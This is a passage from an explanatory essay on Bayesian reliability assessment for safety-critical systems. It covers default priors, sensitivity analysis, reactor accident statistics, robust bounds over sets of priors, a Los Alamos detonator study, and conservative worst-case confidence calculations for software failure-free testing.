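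None of this helps when the pump never fails, because a run without failures is consistent with a low prior mean. The result under the constrained prior then depends heavily on the mean the analyst specified. With a specified mean of 0.0001, the posterior mean after 50 demands without a failure is 0.000099, almost unchanged. With a specified mean of 0.01, it is 0.0049. The specified means differ by a factor of 100, and the posterior means still differ by a factor of about 50.

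### A clean record and two default priors

A long test reduces the influence of the prior's specified mean, but part of the prior's influence never goes away. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and *n* demands pass without a failure, the posterior mean is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). When *n* is large, this is roughly *a*/*n*, so it stays proportional to *a* however long the test runs. Since *a* is 1 for the uniform prior and 0.5 for the Jeffreys prior, the uniform prior gives about twice the posterior mean, whether there have been a thousand demands without a failure or a million. An analyst who sets *a* to 0.01 gets about one-fiftieth of the Jeffreys figure. After ten failures in a long test, however, the uniform and Jeffreys results differ by only about 5%.

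Confidence statements also depend on the prior. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, considered India's 394 reactor-years without a major accident, which officials had cited as proof of safety. With a flat prior, he found 33% confidence that the accident frequency was below 1 in 1,000 reactor-years. The Jeffreys prior would have given 63%. Raju's argument that the record doesn't prove safety doesn't depend on either figure, because even if the frequency were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 394 reactor-years without a major accident would be 67%.

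A uniform prior meant to express ignorance can also give different results depending on whether it is applied to a system's parts or to the whole. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, considered a system that fails if either of its two components fails. In ten tests, one component failed once and the other never failed. Putting a uniform prior on each component and combining the results gives the system an expected failure probability of 24%. Putting a uniform prior on the system and counting one failure in ten gives 17%. Guarro explains that the two approaches were never equivalent, since uniform priors on both components imply a non-uniform prior on the system.

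The conflict is worse when a system has many components and no recorded failures. Suppose 50 components must all work, and the system passes ten tests without any failure. A uniform prior on the system gives an expected failure probability of 8%, while uniform priors on the components give 99%. Switching to the Jeffreys prior doesn't remove the conflict, because its consistency across scales applies to one unknown quantity at a time. An analyst still has to decide whether to apply the default prior to the system or to its components, and no default rule makes that decision.

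### One assumption at a time

No default prior is neutral, but analysts can at least check how much the result depends on the prior they chose. In a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes each input in turn, keeping the others at their base-case values, and records the result. The method takes little effort, is easy to explain, and shows which inputs matter most when changed alone.

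A sensitivity test that changes one input at a time can miss the effect of several errors together. Take two pumps, either of which can do the job, each with a pfd of 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million demands. Raising either pump's pfd to 1 in 100 makes joint failure ten times as likely. If the analyst was that optimistic about both pumps, perhaps because they share a design, joint failure is a hundred times as likely, and changing one pfd at a time doesn't reveal this. Changing the pfds also doesn't test the independence assumption, which mattered so much for the three control rods. Raju points to the Fukushima nuclear complex, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup diesel generators at once. If the generators had failed independently, each with a 10% chance per year, the probability would have been about 1 in 100 billion.

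The method also tests only the inputs the analyst thinks of, and it is easy to overlook the family of the prior. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the Idaho pump's pfd exceeds 3 in 1,000. She uses a beta prior, keeps its mean at 0.001, and sets its first parameter to 0.5, then 1, then 2. After 50 clean demands, the probability that the pfd exceeds the threshold is 6.9%, 4.3% and 1.5% respectively. No other value of that parameter raises the probability above about 8%, so the result looks reasonably stable.

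A suspected fault changes this result, as it did for the reactor protection system, even with the prior mean still at 0.001. If the pump has a one-in-three chance of a manufacturing defect that makes its pfd slightly more than 3 in 1,000, and otherwise has a pfd of zero, the same 50 clean demands leave a 30% probability that the pfd exceeds 3 in 1,000. For pfds this small, beta and gamma distributions have practically the same form. Trying several gamma priors therefore tests the gamma's parameters but not the assumption that the prior is a gamma. The sensitivity study that might have supported the core-melt estimate would also have left that assumption untested.

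Comparing a beta prior with a logistic-normal one is a broader test, because it changes the family of distributions. Kelly and colleagues credit this suggestion to a handbook on parameter estimation that Atwood and others wrote for the NRC in 2003 (NUREG/CR-6823). But the logistic-normal is also a smooth curve, and it doesn't represent a specific suspicion such as the manufacturing defect.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, 2009) contains the NRC's broader advice to reactor operators. As of August 2026, the latest version was the 2017 revision. The NRC expects appropriate consideration of uncertainty both in the analyses behind a decision and in the interpretation of their findings. It divides epistemic uncertainty into three types. Parameter uncertainty covers numbers such as failure rates, model uncertainty covers assumptions about how the plant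 behaves, and completeness uncertainty covers whatever the analysis leaves out.

The NRC's 2017 revision already relies on a kind of bound. If a PRA omits a hazard, the operator can extend the analysis, narrow the request so that the hazard doesn't matter, or show that even a deliberately pessimistic estimate would not affect the decision. Operators should report the main contributors to risk separately as well as the total, because some estimates are more pessimistic than others. Fire analyses, for instance, often leave out some of the systems that would limit the damage.

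An analyst could treat the prior in the same way and ask whether any defensible prior would change the decision. The choice of a beta or gamma curve is an assumption about form, much like a modelling assumption, and in the pump example it mattered more than the curve's parameters. An analyst using the NRC's three categories could easily overlook this check, because the prior describes uncertainty about a parameter and so seems to belong in the first category. The analyst may then feel that writing down a distribution has dealt with it.

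### Eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years

The physicist Raju counted eight commercial reactors worldwide that had suffered a significant fuel meltdown by 2012, in 15,247 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, three at Fukushima, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. Reactor vendors were quoting far lower frequencies from their probabilistic risk assessments: 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for Areva's EPR design and 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for Westinghouse's AP1000.

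Raju asked how likely the true frequency was to be as low as these figures. He assumed that accidents were independent and occurred at the same constant rate in every reactor, and he used a flat prior over that rate. The posterior is a gamma distribution with shape parameter 9 and rate parameter 15,247. It gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the frequency is at or below Areva's figure, and 3 × 10⁻²⁵ for Westinghouse's.

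The flat prior has almost no effect on the conclusion here. With the Jeffreys prior, the probability for Areva's figure would be about 2 × 10⁻²², which is thirty times higher but still negligible. Eight accidents are enough data to outweigh either default prior, whereas the two priors gave very different results for India's accident-free record.

Raju varied his other assumptions too. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises the probability for Areva's figure to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. He considers this count incorrect, because each damaged reactor also contributes to the total operating experience. That is a fair argument about the average rate, but one tsunami struck all three reactors, so they don't fit his assumption of independence. He then let the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience, by at most a factor of 50 since the early reactors. With Fukushima counted as three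 accidents, the probability for Areva's figure became 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. (His tables misdate Three Mile Island and, in one place, Chernobyl, but errors of two years can't rescue a probability this small.)

The limit on improvement matters much more. Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the observed worldwide rate. If the rate has fallen by at most a factor of 50 and is now at Areva's figure, we would expect about 0.14 accidents in the industry's whole history. So the model nearly rules out Areva's claim before any account is taken of how a modern reactor might differ from an old one. None of the eight accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000, and three happened in graphite-moderated reactors, which neither company was offering.

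Apostolakis (2014) made this objection to pooled accident statistics in general. He had defended the Bayesian core-melt estimate in 1979 and was now an NRC commissioner. In *Beware of the Assumptions*, a conference talk that doesn't mention Raju, he argued that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as exchangeable. Events are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to the analyst. He asked his audience to imagine an astronaut whose five predecessors flew similar missions, one of which failed. The failure rate is one in five whether the first or the most recent mission failed, but the astronaut would care a great deal which. By the same method, four assassinations in 211 years give a US president a 1.9% annual risk of assassination. Apostolakis rejected that estimate for a modern president.

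He argues that American reactors changed after Three Mile Island, with new training, equipment and emergency rules, and again after Fukushima, so an accident in 1979 is weak evidence of how often today's plants will melt down. He concludes that pooled frequencies have little value for regulatory decisions and that PRAs better represent current design, operation and regulation.

His own figures show that the American record doesn't contradict American PRAs. One core-damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years gives a mean frequency of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, with a 90% credible interval from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. The mean of recent PRA estimates for 61 US reactors, 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, lies inside that interval. At that rate, the chance of at least one such accident in 3,839 reactor-years would be about one in six. Raju had tested claims nearly a hundred times more optimistic, against a worldwide record with more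 accidents.

Raju's calculation does show that the world's reactors, taken together, never had a core-damage frequency anywhere near 10⁻⁶. A vendor who claims that frequency for a new design must therefore show that it is hundreds of times safer than the historical average, and the main evidence for this is the PRA itself. Raju goes further and calls the method seriously flawed. He cites an example from another industry, Boeing's prediction that the 787's batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, when it happened twice in 52,000. Such failures are a good reason to distrust very low PRA figures, though they don't show how wrong any particular one is.

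Apostolakis shows that a pooled average need not apply to any one plant, but agreement with a single accident is weak evidence that the PRA figures do. He also says that PRAs "do not 'predict' the future" but inform the decision-makers' current state of knowledge. If so, it is hard to see what record could count against them.

His objection also makes the choice of prior matter again. American reactors had no large early releases of radioactivity in those 3,839 reactor-years, and Apostolakis reports a mean frequency of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ without stating his prior. The Jeffreys prior would give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is about six times as high and above his 95th percentile. Excluding Three Mile Island and the years before it as no longer relevant would make the core-damage estimate sensitive to the prior too, because the remaining 3,500 or so American reactor-years had no core damage. The confidence that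 the true frequency is no higher than the PRA mean of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ would then be 15% with a flat prior and 44% with the Jeffreys prior.

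## How are bounds over a set of admissible priors calculated?

An analyst calculates probability bounds by defining the set of admissible priors and finding the lowest and highest posterior probabilities they produce. *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993) credits the statistician I. J. Good with the idea that vague prior knowledge calls for a class of distributions, and James Berger with reviving it in 1984.

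If the lowest and highest results are far apart, Ruggeri's *Bayesian Robustness* recommends asking the experts for more detail, which shrinks the set of priors, or collecting more data. If neither is possible, the analyst can report the range next to the preferred value.

*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) explains two ways statisticians interpret the set. In sensitivity analysis, every prior in the set should be reasonable on its own. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, which Peter Walley set out in a 1991 textbook, the set as a whole describes the assessor's beliefs, and individual priors may look odd. The calculations are much the same, but the interpretation matters when an odd prior produces the worst result, because a critic can dismiss that result only under the first interpretation.

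### Five ways to define the set

- A parametric family uses one formula and lets its parameters vary within stated ranges. For a pfd *p*, the set might contain every prior whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1), with *a* anywhere from 0.5 to 2.
- A quantile set fixes how much probability falls in each of several intervals, but not how the probability is spread within them. A moment set fixes averages instead, such as the mean pfd.
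- A density-ratio band keeps the prior's density, apart from rescaling, between a lower and an upper curve.
- A probability box gives a lower and an upper limit, for every value *x*, on the probability that the pfd is at most *x*.
- A contamination set starts from a base prior π₀ and replaces a share *e* of it with some other distribution *q*. Each member has the form (1 − *e*)π₀ + *e* × *q*.

Pericchi reviews the advantages of most of these. Parametric families are easy to calculate with and explain, but they may be too narrow. Experts find it natural to state quantiles, but a set defined by quantiles includes "very wild priors". The two curves of a density-ratio band can be very hard to assess.

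The prior for the defective pump in the earlier sensitivity test belongs to a moment set. Suppose the assessor fixes only the mean pfd, at 0.001. After 50 clean demands, the probability that the pfd exceeds 3 in 1,000 can be anything from 0 to 30%, depending on the prior. The pump prior, with its one-in-three chance of a defect, gives the 30%, so it is the worst case among all priors with this mean.

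### Why the extremes sit on a few points

A posterior probability is a ratio. For the claim that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, after *n* demands without a failure, the confidence is

∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ π(*p*) d*p* over pfds up to 0.001, divided by ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ π(*p*) d*p* over all pfds.

The prior π appears in both integrals, so the most pessimistic prior does not always give the most pessimistic posterior. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) has an example that carries over to a pfd. If the pfd is 0.1 with probability 80%, 0.8 with probability 10% and 0.9 with probability 10%, then after one clean demand the chance that the next one fails is 12.9%. Moving the 10% on 0.8 up to 0.9 makes the prior more pessimistic, but the chance of failure falls to 12.2%. This is because a system with a pfd of 0.9 is half as likely to pass the test as one with a pfd of 0.8, so the clean demand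 is stronger evidence against it.

Lavine's method finds the extreme value of such a ratio by testing one candidate at a time. It finds the lowest confidence as follows.

1. Choose a candidate value *v*, such as 0.7.
2. Give each pfd a score. If the pfd satisfies the claim, the score is (1 − *v*) times the likelihood. If not, it is −*v* times the likelihood. A prior gives confidence below *v* exactly when its average score is negative.
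3. Find the lowest average score that any prior in the set can have. If it is negative, the lowest confidence is below *v*. Otherwise it is at least *v*.
4. Choose a new *v* halfway along the range that remains, and repeat until the range is as small as required.

Step 3 is easier than the original problem because the average score has no denominator. The average score of an equal mixture of two priors is halfway between their average scores, so mixing never gives a better score than the better of the two. The search therefore needs to cover only the extreme priors, those that are not mixtures of other priors in the set. In the set of all distributions, the extreme priors put all their probability on a single pfd. In a contamination set with no restriction on *q*, they consist of the base prior plus one point that carries the whole share *e*.

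In a quantile set, the extreme priors put all of each interval's probability at one point. Salako and Muhammad trace this result to Moreno and Cano (1991) and use it for claims such as surviving the next 1,000 demands. To see why one point is enough, take any prior in the set and let *v* be the posterior result it gives, so that its average score is zero. For a claim of this kind, the score varies continuously with the pfd, so the average score within an interval equals the score at some point in that interval. Moving all the interval's probability to that point keeps the overall average at zero and the posterior result at *v*. The analyst can therefore search over one number per interval instead of every possible distribution.

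Salako and Muhammad stress that nobody has to believe these spiky priors. The assessor believes the interval probabilities, and the spiky prior is the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

Not every set has its extremes at isolated points. With a density band, the extreme prior follows the upper curve for some pfds and the lower curve for the rest. Lavine took a uniform base prior and let the density fall to a fraction *k* of it or rise to 1/*k* times it. After ten trials without a failure, the highest chance of failure on the next trial was 0.087 with no leeway, 0.133 with *k* = 0.5 and 0.242 with *k* = 0.1. (The exact figure with no leeway is 1/12, or 0.083, because his algorithm stops within a small tolerance.)

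### One per cent of anything else

For a contamination set, the bound has a simple formula. Let *C* be the confidence under the base prior and *m* the overall probability that the base prior gave to the test result. Let *H* be the highest probability of that result for any pfd that violates the claim. A contamination lowers the confidence most if it puts its whole share *e* on the pfd that gives *H*. The share then adds *e* × *H* to the denominator of the ratio and nothing to the numerator, so

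lowest confidence = (1 − *e*)*mC* / [(1 − *e*)*m* + *eH*].

Confidence is highest when the share is put on a pfd of zero, because a system with that pfd always passes the test. This adds *e* to both the numerator and the denominator.

In the reactor example, the base prior is uniform and the system passes 4,602 demands without a failure. The base confidence *C* is 0.99. Under the uniform prior, this result has probability *m* = 1/4,603, or about 0.0002. The most favourable pfd that still violates the claim is just above 1 in 1,000. A system with that pfd would pass all 4,602 demands with a probability of about 0.999⁴⁶⁰², so *H* is about 0.01.

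With *e* = 0.01, the numerator is 0.000213 and the denominator is 0.000315, so the lowest confidence is about 68%. An assessor who is 99% committed to the uniform prior and leaves the other 1% completely open can therefore no longer claim 99% confidence. With *e* = 0.1, the lowest confidence is about 16%. The highest confidence stays above 99.9% in both cases.

The confidence falls sharply, as it did with the suspected fault, because a clean run is very unlikely under the uniform prior. A system with a pfd just above 1 in 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of a clean run, but that is 46 times the chance under the uniform prior. By Bayes' theorem, a clean run therefore multiplies the odds on the contamination by 46, which raises a 1% share to 32% and a 10% share to 84%.

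The lowest confidence is far less sensitive to contamination when the base prior gave the clean run a higher probability. The more optimistic prior from the earlier comparison, which is equivalent to the uniform prior plus 999 earlier clean demands, gave the 4,602 clean demands an 18% chance. With *e* = 0.1, the lowest confidence is 99.0%, compared with 99.6% without contamination. This low sensitivity doesn't show that the optimistic prior is correct, so the assessor still has to justify it, for example with 999 real clean demands.

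Sivaganesan's calculations show the same effect in a different problem. His base prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 2, and a single measurement has a variance of 1. He calculated how much probability the 95% credible interval could hold if 10% of the prior were uncertain. For a measurement of 1.0, it could hold between 94.5% and 95.1%. For a measurement of 3.0, which agrees less well with the prior, it could hold between 86.1% and 96.3%. According to Pericchi, sets built around a base prior generally give wider bounds when the data conflict with that prior.

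More testing can bring the lowest confidence in the reactor example back to 99%. As the test gets longer, the chance that a system with a pfd just above 1 in 1,000 passes falls much faster than the overall probability of passing under the uniform prior. Getting back to 99% takes about 9,100 failure-free demands for *e* = 0.01 and about 11,800 for *e* = 0.1. An assessor who can't justify a better prior therefore needs a test two to two-and-a-half times as long as the original.

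Ruggeri lists contamination sets that allow any *q* as an example of classes that are easy to compute but useless. That is a fair complaint for a smooth physical quantity, since nobody expects a spike of probability exactly where it lowers confidence most. It is less convincing for software, because a program may contain one particular fault that gives it one particular pfd, like the suspected fault that would make the reactor system's pfd 1.2 in 1,000. A 1% chance of that fault, with the uniform prior for the rest, gives 84% confidence after the 4,602 clean demands. The exact worst case is contrived, but a plausible suspicion accounts for much of the lost confidence.

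### Wider sets, and smoother ones

The bounds depend heavily on the set of admissible priors. The table gives the lowest and highest confidence that the reactor system's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, after 4,602 failure-free demands in every case.

| Admissible priors | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The uniform prior alone | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Density proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1), with *a* from 0.5 to 2 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
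| Density-ratio band whose upper curve is flat and ten times its flat lower curve | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| Uniform prior with 1% of any other distribution | 68% | 99.98% |
| Uniform prior with 10% of any other distribution | 16% | 99.998% |
| Uniform prior with 1% of any distribution whose density never rises with the pfd | 99.0% | 99.98% |
| Same probability as the uniform prior in every interval of width 1 in 10,000 | 98.4% | 99.4% |
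| Same probability as the uniform prior in every interval of width 1 in 1,000 | 49.7% | 99.99% |
| Probability box within one percentage point of the uniform prior's cumulative curve | 0% | 100% |

The probability box gives vacuous bounds, even though it looks strict. The uniform prior puts only 0.1% of its probability on pfds up to 1 in 1,000. If the cumulative probability can be one percentage point lower, a prior in the box can put zero probability on that range, and no test result can raise a probability of zero. For rare failures, an assessor has to state the limits of the box as proportions of the small probabilities involved.

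The quantile sets show how much detail the assessor must supply. With intervals of width 1 in 1,000, only one interval satisfies the claim. The worst prior puts that interval's probability at its upper end and the next interval's probability at its lower end. Both then sit at practically the same pfd, 1 in 1,000, so test results can't distinguish them and the confidence is about one half. With intervals a tenth as wide, the worst prior can't move probability nearly as far, and the lowest confidence rises to 98.4%. As the intervals shrink further, the bounds approach the result for the uniform prior.

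An expert can't reliably state probabilities for thousands of intervals, so *Local Robustness And Influence* uses derivatives to find the intervals with the most influence on the posterior range. Ruggeri applied the same idea to accidents at a company, starting with only the prior's quartiles fixed. The estimated accident rate per worker could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.58. He then split the most influential of the four intervals, and the range shrank to between 0.15 and 0.24.

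Specifying the prior in more detail can also settle a practical question. Ruggeri studied which of eight classes of cast-iron gas pipe in a city network failed most often. When he fixed three quantiles of each prior, the failure rate was between 0.147 and 0.305 per kilometre per year for small, shallow pipes under roads and between 0.116 and 0.167 for large, shallow pipes under roads, so the ranges overlapped. When he fixed seven quantiles, the ranges narrowed to 0.187 to 0.249 and 0.127 to 0.147. Small, shallow pipes under roads now had the highest failure rate of the eight classes under every prior in the set.

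Restricting the shape of the prior can tighten the bounds without specifying more quantiles. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, considered contaminations that keep the whole prior unimodal (single-peaked). Ruggeri reports a calculation by Berger and O'Hagan in which fixing the prior's quantiles bounded the posterior probability of one interval between 21% and 60%. Also requiring the prior to be unimodal narrowed the bounds to 32% and 45%, because it rules out priors made of isolated points, which cause most of the width between the bounds.

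The bound also depends on where the peak is. In the reactor example, a uniform density with a narrow spike just above 1 in 1,000 has a single peak, so unimodality alone leaves the lowest confidence at 68%. Requiring that the density never rise with the pfd puts the peak at zero and rules out this spike. The uniform prior is then the most pessimistic member of the set, and the confidence can't fall below 99.0% however large *e* is. Sivaganesan also fixes the location of the peak and limits its height. For five electronic components with a total life of 6,500 hours, he found that the probability of a mean life above 800 hours was between 91% and 96%, even with 10% contamination.

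A shape restriction is therefore a strong claim about the system. An assessor who assumes that the density never rises with the pfd has ruled out, before any test, a particular suspicion that the pfd is 1.2 in 1,000. If the assumption has no engineering basis, the tight bounds have the same problem as the single prior, but it is harder to see.

At the other extreme is the set of all distributions, which Pericchi says usually gives posterior bounds of 0 and 1. He describes near-ignorance sets as a compromise. These give vacuous bounds on the main question before the data arrive, but not afterwards. One such set, associated with Walley, contains every beta prior whose two parameters add up to a fixed weight. With a weight of 1, the confidence that the reactor system's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 can be anything from 0 to 100% before the test. After 4,602 clean demands, it is at least 99.0% with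 a weight of 1 and at least 94.4% with a weight of 2. The data can narrow these bounds because all the priors are smooth beta curves, so a near-ignorance set still assumes a particular shape for the prior.

### Twenty-five detonators

In *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions* (2017), Picard and Vander Wiel applied these ideas at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy requires that the probability of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a million per credible accident. One such accident is a worker dropping a wrench on a detonator. In tests, a 2.5 kg anvil fell on 25 detonators from heights of 45 to 90 cm, and 14 of them fired.

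Picard and Vander Wiel treated an anvil drop of 5 cm as equivalent to the dropped tool. They wanted to calculate the probability that the chance of firing at 5 cm is below one in a million. Since nobody had tested below 45 cm, they extrapolated with a probit model, in which the chance of firing rises with the logarithm of the height along the cumulative curve of a normal distribution.

The scientist in charge of the tests made two judgements before they began. He expected half the detonators to fire at a height of about 70 cm, give or take a factor of 1.2. He also expected this height to be about twice the height at which 10% would fire, give or take a factor of 1.5. Picard and Vander Wiel first turned each judgement into a single distribution. This gave a posterior probability of 0.452161 that the detonators met the requirement, which they printed to six decimals to mock the precision.

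To build a set of distributions, they looked at how much probability each distribution put outside the scientist's stated range. The distribution for the 70 cm estimate put 16% on each side. They decided that anything from 5% to 25% on each side would fit what he had said equally well. This gave a four-cornered region of parameters for each judgement. They calculated the posterior at all 16 combinations of corners, and the results ranged from 0.30 to 0.65.

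The spread comes mainly from the scientist's judgement of the ratio of heights. Changing the prior for that ratio moves the result by about 0.3, while changing the prior for the 70 cm estimate moves it by at most 0.07, so further questions to the scientist should concentrate on the ratio. The ratio is also harder to judge, because it determines how quickly the chance of firing falls at low heights. Picard and Vander Wiel simulated curves from the priors before using the data, and the results confirmed that the scientist had only limited intuition about one-in-a-million events.

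The range from 0.30 to 0.65 is narrower than a bound over every prior that fits the scientist's statements. All 16 priors belong to the same smooth families, so none contains a spike. The calculation also covered only the corners of the region. Picard and Vander Wiel recommend extra runs inside it, because an extreme value can occur there.

The edge of the set is partly arbitrary. Two almost identical priors can fall on opposite sides of it, but the calculation needs a sharp edge to have a minimum and a maximum. The bounds will be too narrow if an overconfident expert makes the set too small, and too wide if a committee includes every member's favourite prior. An analyst can check the set by simulating data from its most extreme priors and seeing whether the results cover what the expert considers possible. If the real data later fall outside that range, the analyst has to either keep a set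 that predicted badly or choose a new one after seeing them.

In an earlier report on the same tests, *Imprecise Probability Methods for Weapons UQ*, Picard and Vander Wiel (2016) say that bounds add little when data are plentiful or experts are already almost certain, and are unnecessary when every plausible prior is uninformative. The last exception is doubtful for a system that has never failed, because the uniform and Jeffreys priors can give expected failure probabilities that differ by a factor of two.

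The most important result came from changing the model instead of the prior. The Weibull model, another standard curve for such data, fits the tests between 45 and 90 cm almost as well as the probit model does. But it falls more slowly at low heights, so it gives a much higher chance of firing at 5 cm. With the same 16 priors, the probability that the detonators met the requirement was between 0.01 and 0.07, which doesn't overlap with the probit model's range of 0.30 to 0.65. No physical theory of detonators favoured either curve. An analyst who admits both models has to report a range from 0.01 to 0.65.

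## What can a few justified beliefs and failure-free testing support?

A regulator deciding whether to license a system cares mostly about the pessimistic end of such a range. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) calculates only that end, often from one or two beliefs that the assessor can justify. If the worst result still supports the claim, the assessor can make it without defending a complete prior.

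Bishop and colleagues used this approach to examine the kind of shortcut that came up in the Sizewell discussions. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a component's pfd is below 1 in 100,000, and therefore claims 1 in 1,000 as if it were certain. Bishop and colleagues asked whether this hundredfold margin makes up for the 1% doubt.

### The doubt sets a floor

Suppose the assessor believes only that the pfd is at most *y*, with confidence 1 − *x*, where *x* is the doubt. The worst case follows in four steps.

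1. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is the mean of the assessor's distribution for the pfd.
2. A share 1 − *x* of the probability lies between 0 and *y*. The mean is highest if all of it sits at *y*, where it contributes *y*(1 − *x*).
3. The remaining share *x* lies above *y*. The mean is highest if all of it sits at 1, meaning a system that always fails, where it contributes *x*.
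4. The total is *y*(1 − *x*) + *x*, or *x* + *y* − *xy*. The assessor can't justify any lower failure probability from this belief alone.

With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.00001, the result is 0.01001, or about 1 in 100. The engineer's claim of 1 in 1,000 was therefore ten times too optimistic for the stated belief. A stronger claim about the pfd would not help, because even *y* = 0 leaves a failure probability of 0.01. To support 1 in 1,000 with a claim of 1 in 10,000, the engineer would need 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. Bishop and colleagues call the result disappointing and doubt that it has much practical use on its own.

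A short failure-free test greatly reduces the worst-case failure probability, because a system that always fails can't pass even one demand. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior still has only two points, but the doubtful share moves down to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) that is low enough for the system to have passed the test and high enough to affect the result. In their example, the assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 2,000. Before testing, the worst-case failure probability is 0.0105. After 50 failure-free demands, it is 0.000573, and the doubtful 1% is at a pfd of about 0.02.

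Further testing adds little. The worst-case figure can never fall below 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, because the assessor has given no reason to think the pfd is any lower than that.

### Worst-case confidence after 4,602 demands

The same reasoning applies to the claim that the reactor protection system's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) derives the general formula for worst-case confidence in a bound. Suppose the assessor's only belief is a prior probability *t* that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000, and the system then passes 4,602 demands.

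1. The share *t* satisfies the claim wherever it lies between 0 and 1 in 10,000. The clean run supports it least at the upper end, where a system passes with probability 0.9999⁴⁶⁰², or 0.631.
2. The share 1 − *t* does most damage just above 1 in 1,000. There it violates the claim, but only narrowly, and such a system still passes with probability 0.999⁴⁶⁰², or 0.0100.
3. By Bayes' theorem, the worst-case confidence is 0.631*t* / [0.631*t* + 0.0100(1 − *t*)].

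The clean run therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 63, whatever the value of *t*. The last column of the table shows how long a clean run would have to be for 99% confidence, calculated with the same formula.

| Prior probability *t* that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000 | Worst-case confidence in "at most 1 in 1,000" after 4,602 clean demands | Clean demands needed for 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
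| 0.9 | 99.8% | 2,663 |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 5,103 |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 7,543 |
| 0.01 | 38.9% | 10,206 |

An assessor with *t* = 0.9 needs fewer demands than the 4,602 required under the uniform prior, so the worst-case calculation does not always require more testing. The two calculations require the same number of demands when *t* is about 0.61.

Under the uniform prior, *t* is only 0.0001. If an assessor held only that belief, the worst-case confidence after 4,602 failure-free demands would be 0.6%, compared with 99% under the uniform prior. Nearly all of the 99% comes from how the uniform prior spreads the other 99.99% of its probability, mostly over systems that fail often.

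The calculation assumes that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), use the same worst-case approach without this assumption.

### Evidence for the prior belief

The assessor now has to justify one number instead of a whole curve, but the result can change from 39% to 99.8% depending on that number. To justify it, developers often point to the standard they followed. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, object that nobody has a scientific basis for saying that a given set of precautions brings the pfd below a given threshold. They are also wary of expert judgement. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right, but an expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns the true pfd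 of a good one.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assessor start with past systems that were similar and passed similar verification, and estimate what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation. The assessor then lowers this figure to be cautious. Failure-free simulation can raise it again.

Developers already make a version of this argument when they say their earlier products worked. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) turned it into a calculation in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. They treat a development process as a source of many possible programs, some of which have no faults. The assessor starts out 95% confident that at least 90% of the process's products are fault-free.

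In their simplest model, every faulty product has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. If ten earlier products have each passed 10,000 demands, the worst-case doubt falls from 5% to 2.1%. With fifty such products, it falls to 0.05%. Testing the original ten products on a million demands each leaves it at 2.1%, because, under this model, a product that passes 10,000 demands is already almost certainly fault-free. Only more products can show how consistent the process is, but few developers of critical systems have fifty comparable ones.

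In a more realistic model, which assumes nothing about the pfds of faulty products, clean records can increase the worst-case doubt if the assessor states too few beliefs. When the assessor stated only one belief about the share of fault-free products and one about the share that are faulty but still pass their tests, ten clean records raised the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. These beliefs did not rule out a process that makes products with a few faults that are still very reliable, and such a process would be very likely to produce clean records. After the assessor added a second belief about fault-free products and an upper limit on the share of faulty ones that pass, ten clean records reduced the doubt to 3.5% and fifty reduced it to 0.8%.

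### From 4,602 demands to more than 39,000

Salako and Muhammad solved the problem for quantile sets with any number of intervals. The claim they consider is that the software will handle its next *m* demands without failing.

The worst prior again puts each interval's probability at one point. Their theorem shows that, after a clean test, these points depend on a single pivot value of the pfd. Each interval's probability sits as close to the pivot as the assessor's beliefs allow, which means at the upper end of intervals below the pivot, at the lower end of intervals above it, and at the pivot itself in the interval that contains it. This is the worst case because a system with a pfd near the pivot is good enough to have passed the test but bad enough to risk failing on future demands.

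If the test included failures, there is also a second, lower pivot, and probability moves away from it. In the lowest intervals, probability moves down towards zero, where the observed failures would have been almost impossible, so the failures count as heavily as possible against the best systems.

Salako and Muhammad compared this worst case with the uniform prior that Littlewood and Wright had used. They kept only the probabilities it assigns to three intervals of pfd: up to 1 in a million, from there to a cut-off, and above the cut-off. The table shows how many failure-free demands each claim needs.

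| Claim | Uniform prior | Worst case, cut-off 1 in 10,000 | Worst case, cut-off 1 in 50,000 | Worst case, cut-off 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.0% chance of surviving the next 46 demands | 4,602 | 46,861 | 39,294 | 40,440 |
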